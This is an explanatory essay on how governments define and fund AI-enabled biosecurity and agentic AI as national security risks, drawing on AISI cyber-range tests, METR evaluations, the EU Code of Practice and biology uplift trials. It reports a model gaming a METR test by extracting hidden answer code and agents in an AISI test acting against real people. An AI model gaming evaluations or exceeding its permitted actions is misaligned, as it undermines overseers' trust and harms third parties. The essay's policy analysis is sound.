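# Biosecurity and agentic AI as national security risk categories, and how governments fund them

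## Frontier models, AI agents and biosecurity

Governments have begun to include biosecurity and agentic AI in their national security plans and budgets, alongside the older risk category of frontier AI models. The biosecurity category covers biological harm that AI makes easier to cause, while the agentic category covers AI systems that do things their operators did not permit. The United Kingdom went furthest in its Budget of 28 October 2026, which funds a National AI Biosecurity Initiative and a National Agentic Security Unit. The vocabulary comes from computing, public health and arms control, and official documents do not always use it consistently.

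### The terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. One example is GPT-6 Astra, from the American company OpenAI, which can draft a complaint to a landlord and find the mistake in a spreadsheet. The UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), agreed by 28 countries and the European Union, defines frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A model therefore stops being a frontier model when better ones overtake it, even if its own capabilities haven't changed. The declaration also includes narrow AI with harmful capabilities, which could include a specialised model for biology.

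An AI agent is a system that uses a model to plan and carry out many-step tasks with tools, with little human direction. For example, an agent with a browser and a payment card can compare fares, fill in the forms and buy plane tickets, whereas a chatbot would only suggest flights. In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for the leading AI developers, says that an agent adds planning, memory, the use of external tools and the ability to run a complex workflow by itself to the underlying model. A person usually has to act on a chatbot's error before it does any damage, but an agent can do damage directly by making a wrong purchase, deleting a file or logging in to somebody else's computer.

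Biosecurity means protection against biological harm. Examples include an airport officer confiscating an apple that might carry a pest and a laboratory manager locking the freezer that holds dangerous samples. Biosecurity can be confused with biosafety and biodefence. Biosafety is protection against accidents with biological material, such as the gloves and sealed cabinet that keep a technician from infecting herself. Biodefence is preparation for a biological attack, such as a government's stockpile of smallpox vaccine. The terms overlap because official definitions of biosecurity differ on whether it covers natural and accidental outbreaks as well as deliberate ones. A flu surveillance programme therefore counts as biosecurity spending only under the wider definition.

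A dual-use capability can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. In software, for example, the same skill in finding flaws can be used to repair a program or break into it. In biology, the Forum points to a model that produced a new hypothesis about how cancer cells behave in 2025, and it warns that agents able to coordinate such biological tools may also make misuse easier. A government that banned a dual-use capability would also lose the cures and software repairs it makes possible.

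### From safety to security, 2023 to 2025

Governments first took up frontier models as a safety issue. In November 2023 the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The signatories of its declaration, including China and the United States, saw serious harm coming from deliberate misuse and from "unintended issues of control", where a system departs from what humans intended. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration therefore contained early versions of both newer categories, biosecurity and agentic AI. On the summit's second day a smaller group, without China, recognised the importance of governments and companies working together to test the next generation of models. The UK government (2023) said these tests would cover "critical national security, safety and societal risks", so security was one of several concerns from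 the start.

Britain and the United States announced public AI safety institutes within a week of each other in 2023. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, Donelan (2023), then technology secretary, told a House of Lords committee that the Prime Minister had announced the British AI Safety Institute on 26 October. It launched on 2 November out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team then about four months old. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ministers initially promised to test models before and after release for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) announced the American counterpart, a body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal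 standards agency. According to NIST (2023), that announcement was made on 1 November at the British summit.

Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. On 14 February, at the Munich Security Conference, Peter Kyle, by then the technology secretary, renamed the British body the AI Security Institute (AISI). The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new joint team with the Home Office on criminal misuse, a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, and an end to the institute's focus on bias and freedom of speech. It also quoted Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with dropping bias from its remit. Kyle (2025) told Parliament's science committee that the new name reflected risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological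 weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

Kyle's examples all concern what people do with AI. They omit the other Bletchley worry, that a system could slip out of control, but the government had not dropped that concern. In a ministerial statement of 24 February (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025), the government cited the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the possibility that risks will come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. It described AISI as critical to dealing with these risks.

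Critics objected to the shift on two grounds. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, said in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* that the government seemed to be moving away from safety and towards national security, and he feared that this would leave some issues neglected. In the *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute, an American critic of the industry, read the defence partnership as a sign that the state wanted to use frontier AI in its own security apparatus, where the models' vulnerabilities would endanger national security. The second objection relates to a distinction that budgets often blur, between money to use a technology for defence and money to reduce the risk it poses.

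Washington made its change on 3 June 2025, for different political reasons. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick announced that the US institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for backdoors and other covert malicious behaviour in adversaries' AI systems. Its listed tasks do not mention loss of control over a domestic system. Both rewritten remits therefore still name biology, but the danger from agents has some place in London's and hardly any in Washington's.

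### What the measurements showed by late 2026

In *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, the British minister Jarvis (2026) told a cybersecurity conference in Glasgow on 22 April that the recent leap in frontier models "means agentic AI has arrived". As evidence he cited Claude Mythos Preview, a model the American company Anthropic had announced two weeks earlier, which he said had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws by itself.

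AISI had tested that model, and its results make the claim more concrete. The institute builds cyber ranges, which are imitation computer networks where an attacker can practise. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and requires 32 steps from first reconnaissance to complete takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole chain, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model averaged 16. The range measures whether a model can string many separate skills together without help, which single puzzles do not test. The network was an easy target, though, because it had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly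 defended systems once someone had given it access to the network.

These figures were soon out of date. In May AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones and 3 of 10 on a second range that the earlier version had failed to solve, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. On 1 December AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), about a range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models in the title solved the range in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time the institute used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

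Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the agents began on one machine with a network connection and no passwords. They had to obtain the stored, scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research department's Windows systems, and nobody told them how. They formed hypotheses about the network's defences, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

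Several things made the task easier than an attack on a real company. AISI tested the models without the safeguards that the public versions carry. No human security team was watching, and one Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also let the agents reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer machines. This weakens the result somewhat, because the test was notable for having no planted route. Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), cautioned in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today. But Help Net Security quotes him as saying it is possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks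 unaided. He expected openly downloadable models to reach similar ability during 2027, because AISI finds that they trail the frontier by four to six months. If he is right, a safeguard that exists only inside one company's product would delay wider access to this ability by less than a year.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a broader measure called the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as a length of human working time. METR finds how long skilled people need for each task in a set, mostly in software, and runs the model on the same tasks. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds at a chosen rate, usually 50 or 80 per cent. A 50 per cent horizon of ten hours means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours and fails the rest. It does not mean that the model works for ten hours.

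METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from the news site The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase per year. These figures are second-hand and deserve some caution. The title of METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), also states that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

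One reason for the difficulty is that models cheat. In June, METR (2026) detected GPT-5.6 Sol exploiting the test more often than any public model it had run in the same set-up. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's time horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR counted such runs. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a machine can mark. Naam also points to OpenAI's own records of its internal research work, which show much shorter horizons and, from June to October, much slower growth than the charts predict.

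Naam's objection has force for office work and research, where success is often a matter of judgement. It has less force for breaking into a network, where success is easy to verify, for example by checking whether the intruder obtained a password. It may have more force for biology, because work with living material is so untidy, and in any case neither METR's software tasks nor AISI's cyber ranges test a model's knowledge of pathogens. These tests also measure only ability. AISI told the agents to attack on the ranges, so a high score does not show how often an agent would do so unasked. The main evidence on that question comes from the incidents of summer 2026. In one of them, described in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), agents in an AISI cyber test took sustained action against real people, and the institute paused its riskiest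 cyber evaluations while it tightened its controls.

### Why two more names

A frontier model is a type of technology, biosecurity is protection against one kind of harm, and "agentic" describes a way of operating, so a single case can fall under all three. The Frontier Model Forum describes one in which an agent coordinates several biological design tools through a whole workflow with little human involvement. It lists loss of control as a concern, along with misuse by novices and experts. An official with a separate budget line for each category would have to decide which one to use for work on such a case.

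The new names may reflect who has to act on these risks, rather than any newly discovered danger. The Bletchley signatories had written down both misuse in biotechnology and problems of control three years earlier, and AISI's original remit was wide enough for either. An institute that tests models can report what a model is able to do, but it does not screen orders for synthetic DNA, a safeguard on which the Forum puts some weight, or run the company networks that an agent might enter. Others do those jobs, and they need their own mandate and money.

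For budget purposes, a risk category is a named class of danger that a government defines, assigns to an owner, assesses and funds. Naming a danger in a speech, as Jarvis did with agentic AI in Glasgow, does not commit a government to any of this. Including it in a security plan means saying what counts as an instance, who is responsible when something goes wrong, and how to tell whether the danger has grown or shrunk. Why have governments decided to treat biological harm and autonomous agents separately from the models that give rise to both, and have they taken on these obligations as well as naming the categories?

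## What makes something a national security risk category

The four parts of a risk category (a definition, an owner, a method of assessment and money) can be used to test whether a government has taken responsibility for a danger. River flooding, which appears in the UK's National Risk Register of possible emergencies, clearly has all four. Floods are easy to define, and the Environment Agency looks after England's main rivers, publishes maps of the places most at risk, and has a budget for walls and pumps. AI agents and AI-enabled biological harm are much newer risks, and it is less clear that they have all four parts.

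### What goes wrong when a part is missing

According to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), the British Budget gives £40 million to a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to "rogue agentic incidents". Suppose a company tells an agent to tidy up its files and the agent deletes the customer database. This could be classed as a rogue incident or as a clumsy attempt at the task. Without a firm definition, the unit could take on every such deletion or none, and nobody could compare one year's total with the next.

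When nobody is responsible for a danger, people assume that it is somebody else's job. If an AI agent wiped a clinic's appointments, the clinic could call the police, the National Cyber Security Centre or the company that sold the agent, and each might reasonably refer it to another. Nobody would be responsible for noticing that five other clinics had called in the same week.

A method of assessment shows whether the danger is growing. If reported incidents doubled in a year, agents might have become more dangerous, or people might be using twice as many of them. A government that can't distinguish between these explanations also can't tell whether its spending works, and will probably base its funding on recent news.

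Funding is the weak part of American preparations for biological emergencies. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), part of the US health department, pays for vaccines and other countermeasures. According to ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request Highlights*, the Department of Homeland Security identifies the "material threats" that these countermeasures address. The government has therefore defined and assessed the danger and made agencies responsible for it. But ASPR (2026) admits that its stockpile budget "has not kept pace" with the cost of meeting the government's own requirements.

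CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports that ASPR sought $33.2 billion over three years for BARDA, its arm that develops and acquires vaccines, treatments and tests. Funding at 2026 levels would provide $5.3 billion, less than a sixth as much. Agencies have an incentive to ask for more than they need, so the real gap may be smaller. The division of labour probably contributes to the gap, because Homeland Security can add a threat to its list without having to find the money for a vaccine.

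### Technologies, harms, modes and actors

Official lists of risks often mix categories of different kinds. A list may name a source technology (frontier models), a domain of harm (biosecurity), a mode of operation (agentic AI) and an actor (a hostile state). If a hostile state used an AI agent built on a frontier model to help make a pathogen, the case would fall under all four categories. If a different office handled each category, each might leave the case to the others.

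The European Union has a mixed list of this sort. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out safety and security measures that developers of the most advanced models can adopt to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers may choose another route to compliance, but those that sign the Code must always assess four "specified systemic risks":

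- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that a model makes possible
- loss of control, in which humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale and sophisticated cyber-attacks that a model makes possible
- harmful manipulation, meaning the deliberate distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do

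The chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear category is a domain of harm. Loss of control describes a relation between people and a machine, but does not specify the resulting damage. Cyber offence and manipulation are methods that someone might use to steal money or swing an election. An agent that escaped its operators and attacked the electricity grid would fall under both loss of control and cyber offence.

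Elsewhere, the Code separates types of risk from sources of risk. It lists five types according to what is at stake (public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole) and 37 possible sources. The ability to operate autonomously is one of the sources, so the Code treats autonomy as contributing to risk rather than as a separate category. The four specified risks draw on both lists.

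For a developer, the mixture does little harm. Each item needs its own specialists and tests, and if two teams examine the same scenario, the company loses only some time. Overlap matters more in a budget, because if two departments each count the same £10 million laboratory, the government appears to spend £20 million. British ministers also mix different kinds of category. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises resilience to "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats", which are a method, a domain of harm and a technology, so a biological attack planned with AI would count under two of the three.

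The EU's four risks also lack one part of a government risk category, public funding. In the Code, Samwald and colleagues define each risk, make the developer responsible for it and require the developer to assess it by working out scenarios, testing the model, estimating the risk and monitoring after release. They allot no public money because the Code governs companies. A ministry that copied the list into its own plans would still have to decide who in government would be responsible for each risk and how much to spend on it.

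### Threats and hazards in four cases

A threat comes from an actor with intent and capability, such as a burglar, while a hazard, such as a leaking roof, needs no hostile intent. Samwald and colleagues specify the capability behind one kind of threat, hostile cyber operations by non-state groups. They describe the equivalent of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on a single operation, with good equipment but no inside access.

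Official usage often doesn't separate threats from hazards. ASPR counts pandemic influenza as the "largest single threat investment" in its plans, although a flu virus has no intentions, and the EU's chemical-to-nuclear item covers both attacks and accidents. The difference matters for planning because attackers can adapt to defences, as a burglar who finds the door locked may try the window. Past frequency is therefore a fair guide to many hazards but a poor guide to threats. A government can also deter or arrest an attacker, which it can't do to a virus.

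The table applies both distinctions to four cases.

| Case | Source technology | Mode of operation | Domain of harm | Hostile actor | Threat or hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist uses an agent to plan laboratory work | AI model | Agentic | Biological | Terrorist | Threat |
| A natural pandemic | None | None | Biological | None | Hazard |
| An agent under test breaks into a company, though nobody meant it to | AI model | Agentic | Cyber | None, unless the agent counts | Hazard, with doubts |
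| A defensive agent disables a hospital system | AI model | Agentic | Patient care | None | Hazard |

The terrorist's case belongs with biosecurity, even though an agent is at the centre of it, because the agent does what its user wants. It may be breaking the developer's rules, but it hasn't escaped its operator's control, so a unit that deals with rogue agents would have little reason to step in. The agent adds to the terrorist's capability without changing his intent. A man who wants to spread a disease but can't plan the laboratory work is not yet a full threat, and he comes closer to being one when an agent does the planning for him.

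Funding labelled as AI may go towards natural pandemics, which involve no AI. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* describes a new British organisation that will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The lab's remit covers many biological risks, only some of which AI makes worse. Counting its whole budget as protection against AI-enabled biological risk would therefore overstate spending on that risk.

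The agent under test is harder to classify. As in the AISI cyber test that went wrong in the summer of 2026, nobody intended to harm the victims, so the break-in is a hazard under the definition. But the company's security staff would see much the same behavior as in a deliberate attack, including an intruder that tries a second route when they block the first.

A threat, such as a burglar, has ill will and can adapt, unlike a hazard such as rain. An agent can adapt without any ill will, so it fits neither category. The staff defending the network should care mostly about its ability to adapt, and should plan as they would for a threat. The government that deals with the aftermath should care more about the lack of ill will, because it has no enemy to deter or punish and would do better to make the testers fix their set-up. Counting the agent's own goal as intent would make the agent the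 hostile actor, but officials would then have to decide whether software has intentions. They can avoid that question by asking whether the danger adapts.

The EU's list also fits this case badly. If the testers could shut the agent down as soon as they noticed, they had arguably not lost control of it as the Code uses the term. A single break-in is also much smaller than a large-scale cyber-attack.

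In the hospital case, the classification depends on what the operator allowed the agent to do. Suppose the hospital lets the agent disconnect any computer that looks infected, and the agent disconnects the one that stores patients' medication records. This is an ordinary accident, because the agent stayed within its permission. If the hospital had told the agent only to raise an alarm, the same disconnection would be an unauthorized agent action. The harm to patients would be the same in both cases. A unit that investigates only unauthorized actions would therefore miss the first case, and operators could keep incidents out of its statistics by writing very broad permissions.

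### What the word "security" adds

River flooding has all four parts of a risk category, but few people call it a matter of national security. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, gives an influential account of what that label does. The account, called securitization theory, grew out of debates in the 1990s about what "security" means. Its supporters are known as the Copenhagen School, after the peace research institute where Buzan and Wæver worked (Critical Legal Thinking, *Key Concept*, 2025).

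Securitisation theory holds that no issue is a security issue by nature, and that an issue becomes one when somebody labels it as one. The labelling is a speech act, meaning that the words change something as well as describing it. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* quotes the 1998 book: "by saying the words, something is done", as when a person makes a bet or names a ship.

A speaker, typically a political leader, has to present an issue as a threat to the existence of something people value, which scholars call the referent object. This might be the state, the population or the health service. An audience, such as Parliament or the public, then has to accept the claim. If it does, according to E-International Relations, leaders can take the issue out of normal politics, break the usual rules and adopt emergency measures. For instance, a minister who convinced Parliament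 that AI-designed pathogens endangered the nation's survival might ban the publication of a laboratory method without the usual consultation.

The Copenhagen School mostly regards it as bad to treat a problem as a security matter, because doing so means that ordinary politics has failed to deal with it. Wæver also warned in 1995 that the list of security matters could grow until it covered the whole political agenda.

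By this strict standard, the British Budget has hardly securitized AI agents, because a £40 million budget line that Parliament can debate is normal politics and doesn't by itself suspend any rules. The Chancellor, John Healey, did introduce his measures by saying that safeguarding national security is the first duty of any government, which is how a securitizing speech might begin. Other versions of the theory reject the sharp line between normal and exceptional politics. Under those versions, a new unit with "security" in its name could matter even without emergency powers, since it may change who handles an incident and how much of it they keep secret.

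E-International Relations recommends asking who is being protected, from what and by whom, which is useful on any version of the theory. If the answer to "who" is the state, an AI agent that ruined a thousand small shops might never qualify as a national security matter.

The main objection to securitization theory is that some dangers deserve the label. A pandemic virus kills people whether or not politicians call it a security threat. Floyd (2024), in *The Duty to Secure*, asks whether states must sometimes answer objective existential threats with emergency measures. In the chapter *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, she asks when securitizing becomes obligatory rather than merely permissible, and argues that the answer can't depend simply on what politicians believe about the threat. A government could therefore do wrong by failing to securitize a threat, as well as by securitizing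 one needlessly.

Floyd had earlier borrowed criteria from the just war tradition, which concerns when a war is morally defensible, to decide when securitization is justified. Several critics replied in a symposium (Floyd, Loader and colleagues, in *The morality of security*), where Ian Loader discussed the "limits of limiting security practices". One difficulty is that the officials who hold emergency powers often also judge whether the criteria still apply.

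Floyd is surely right about the virus. But if a threat can be real regardless of what anyone says about it, someone needs a way to find out whether it is. The evidence on autonomous agents and AI-enabled biological harm is recent and disputed, so any judgment of the threat depends heavily on the method used to assess it. A government that calls these dangers national security matters before it has such a method can't easily show that they are real and not exaggerated.

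### What counts as defence or security money

The United States sorts federal spending into 20 "functions" according to its purpose, whichever department spends it. National defence is function 050. According to the Congressional Research Service, its subfunction 051 covers the military work of the Department of Defense, 053 covers atomic energy defence activities, mainly at the Department of Energy, and 054 covers other defence-related work such as FBI counterintelligence. The Service's *Defense Primer* (2017) puts the Department of Defense's share of the total at about 96 per cent. Function 050 excludes some spending that a wider definition of defence might include, such as veterans' benefits and homeland security. So a sensor that detects airborne pathogens would normally count as defence if the army bought it for a base, but perhaps not if Homeland Security put the same sensor in a railway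 station.

The last three digits of a federal budget account's code give its subfunction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Functional Categories of the Federal Budget*, so anyone can check how the government classifies the account. The White House's *Budget of the United States Government, Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) still uses this scheme. One Commerce Department account in the White House's budget documents (2026) has a code ending in 376, which puts it outside national defence. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department. If the account that funds it has a similar code, its work on biological weapons isn't counted in the defence total, even though most people would call that work national security.

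Congress uses the totals for each function to express priorities in its annual budget resolution. The binding spending limits instead go to its appropriations committees, which divide the money among twelve subcommittees. Moving AI biosecurity into function 050 would therefore make the defence total look larger without adding any money for vaccines.

NATO has a looser rule, with more at stake. In *The Hague Summit Declaration* of 2025, the allies promised to spend 5 per cent of GDP a year by 2035. At least 3.5 per cent is for core defence, under the alliance's existing definition of defence expenditure. Up to 1.5 per cent is for related purposes: protecting critical infrastructure, defending networks, preparing civilians for emergencies, encouraging innovation and strengthening the defence industry. The allies will review the balance between the two in 2029.

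Much spending on biosecurity and agentic AI could plausibly fit into the related part. A vaccine factory could count as civil preparedness, and a hospital's cyber defences as the protection of networks. This gives governments a reason to relabel money they would have spent anyway. The wording limits how much this helps them, because the core share is a minimum and the related share a maximum, so an ally can't use extra spending on hospitals to make up for spending too little on tanks. In an economy of £3 trillion, roughly the size of Britain's, the core share comes to £105 billion and the related share to £45 billion. Healey's £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative would be less than half of one per cent of the related share, if Britain counted it there.

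British budgets are mostly organised by department. The Treasury sets a spending limit for each one, and "the defence budget" usually means the Ministry of Defence's share. "National security" is a wider category that also includes the intelligence agencies, much of the Home Office and parts of other civil departments. The Cabinet Office, a civil department, announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, which will be an independent non-profit organisation, so anyone who looked only at the Ministry of Defence's budget would probably miss it.

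None of these rules separates spending on a technology for defence from spending against the risk it poses, which is the distinction behind the AI Now Institute's worry about AISI's defence partnership. The British Budget contains both kinds of spending for AI agents. It provides £60 million for the first phase of a national Cyber Shield, which will develop agents for cyber defence, while the £40 million unit for rogue incidents addresses the risk from agents themselves. Adding the two together to get £100 million for "agentic security" would hide this difference.

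The distinction only works if one names both the technology and the danger. The AI Biosecurity Lab, for example, will spend money on AI and on fighting disease, but only some of its work will address harm that AI makes easier. The two kinds of spending can also affect each other. In Professional Security, James Mackay, chief executive of the company MetaCompliance, welcomed the Cyber Shield but said nobody yet knows how far the new tools will "act without human oversight". If the Cyber Shield's agents can disconnect a hospital's computers on their own, the £60 million could cause some of the incidents that the £40 million unit has to investigate.

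## The case for treating AI-enabled biological harm as a security risk

Governments had biosecurity policies long before chatbots became a concern. AI-enabled biological harm is now one part of this much larger subject, whose scope depends on how each country defines biosecurity.

### How official texts define biosecurity

British policy defines biological threats very broadly. The Biological Security Strategy of 2023 aims to make the country resilient to a "spectrum of biological threats" by 2030. The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report published that July, divides the spectrum into natural, accidental and deliberate threats to people, animals and plants. It covers both hostile states' interest in biological weapons and the eradication of the Colorado beetle, a potato pest. It also calls natural outbreaks "threats", as the American agency ASPR does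 with pandemic flu.

The British report describes AI mainly as something that makes the other dangers worse. The UK Government says that AI, better DNA synthesis and laboratory robots are giving more people the skills and knowledge for high-risk research at low cost. It expects this to cause more accidents and to help people who want biological weapons. Officials also use AI for defence, to predict which strains of bird flu might infect humans. For the year to July 2027, ministers planned to look at options for legislation against "dual-use risks from AI-enabled biological capabilities", but they did not promise a law.

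The American National Biodefense Strategy of 2022 also covers natural, accidental and deliberate causes. President Trump's executive order of May 2025 on biological research is much narrower. It restricts federal money for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous and orders tighter rules on the sale of synthetic DNA. It focuses on laboratory work and does not substantively address AI. The administration covered AI and biology two months later in its AI Action Plan, which called for screening customers who order synthetic DNA and gave CAISI a role in testing models for biological risk.

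China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, has the widest scope. It covers epidemics, laboratory safety, invasive species, drug resistance, bioterrorism and biological weapons. It also restricts foreign access to Chinese citizens' genetic material, so even a disease-free blood sample can be a biosecurity matter. The law predates the current generation of AI models and deals with biotechnology in general.

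Defining biological risk broadly, to include natural disease and laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks, makes it easier to win support for spending, because most people remember COVID-19 and few have experienced a biological attack. In *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, an October 2025 article on the history of such weapons, Cross and Carus argue that people who merge all three into one existential threat exaggerate the possible harm. Their objection has some force here. The next pandemic may be very likely, but that isn't evidence that AI makes an attack more likely, so the case for a separate category has to rest on the danger that AI adds.

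### The argument

The argument for a category of AI-enabled biological risk has four premises:

1. AI models supply knowledge that used to belong to experts.
2. Lack of that knowledge is what holds attackers back.
3. Some people or states would use the knowledge to cause harm.
4. Public money can reduce the danger.

All four claims have to be at least partly true. Suppose someone publishes a manual on picking locks. It will cause burglaries only if its instructions work, burglars didn't already have such instructions, and some readers want to burgle. Even then, a government grant for better locks is worth paying only if those locks keep burglars out.

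### What models know

There is good evidence that models have expert knowledge. In early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). AISI's December 2025 trends report found that models were better than biologists with doctorates at working out why an experiment had failed.

Uplift means how much a model helps somebody else, which the model's own score doesn't show. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured uplift on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). For four of the sets, the researchers also had results from experts using the internet, and the novices with AI beat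 the experts on three. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't getting the best results from them.

Besides general-purpose models, scientists also train specialised models directly on DNA and other biological data. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed these tools in the spring of 2025 and concluded that AI could help design fairly simple things, such as individual molecules, but that no existing tool could design a new virus and the data to train such a tool did not exist.

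The general claim that AI can't design a working virus lasted little more than a year. In August 2026 Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, announced that AI had helped to design complete working genomes, according to the Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Sixteen of the designs became viruses that infected and killed bacteria. Viruses of this kind don't infect people, and the scientists still had to make and test them in a laboratory, so the result is a long way from a weapon. The same abilities also have benefits, and the UK Government credits a team at the University of Cambridge with the first vaccine designed entirely by AI.

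Specialised biological tools are hard to use, but AI agents could operate them on a person's behalf. The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief describes two dangers from this. Agents could let a beginner do what a trained biologist does today, and they could let an expert cause harm that nobody could cause before. A government would respond to these dangers differently, because the first increases the number of people it has to worry about and the second makes a few of them more dangerous.

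The brief has little direct evidence for either. It cites a June 2026 study by RAND, an American research organisation, in which agents managed the first steps of choosing and operating several biological tools. Much of the rest reports the concerns of experts at the Forum's member companies and elsewhere, and the Forum calls its findings preliminary. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, which treats the danger as serious, finds no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a biological weapons project, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen.

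### Whether ignorance is what holds attackers back

The best test of whether AI's knowledge is useful in the laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the production of a virus. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use, and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

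On the main measure, completing a core sequence of three tasks, four people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The closest to significance was in cell culture, which means keeping living cells healthy in the laboratory, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others.

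These results don't prove that the models were useless, because so few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. Given the much lower rate in the internet group, they calculate that a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36 per cent of the time.

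The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that someone with AI is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made people anywhere from a quarter less likely to succeed to more than two and a half times as likely. They put the probability that AI helped at all at 85.5 per cent. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one registered in advance. Still, it gives policymakers an upper limit, because an effect much larger than 2.6-fold would not fit the data well.

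The AI group also got further before failing. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps within the later tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This could matter for a real attacker, who doesn't have to stop after eight weeks.

The trial's most worrying result may be that five untrained people, 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet to help them, completed the core sequence. Ignorance therefore wasn't an absolute barrier even without AI. But the participants had advantages that an attacker would lack. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the work, and didn't require anyone to join the tasks into one continuous process. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that the participants could have set up a laboratory or carried out a whole project by themselves.

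The models helped little, even though one of them, o3, had outscored 94 per cent of virologists on a written test. The usual explanation is that lab work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by doing. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because videos show the hand movements. However, more than half of the internet group managed cell culture without a teacher, which leaves some doubt about this explanation because cell culture is supposed to need a lot of tacit knowledge.

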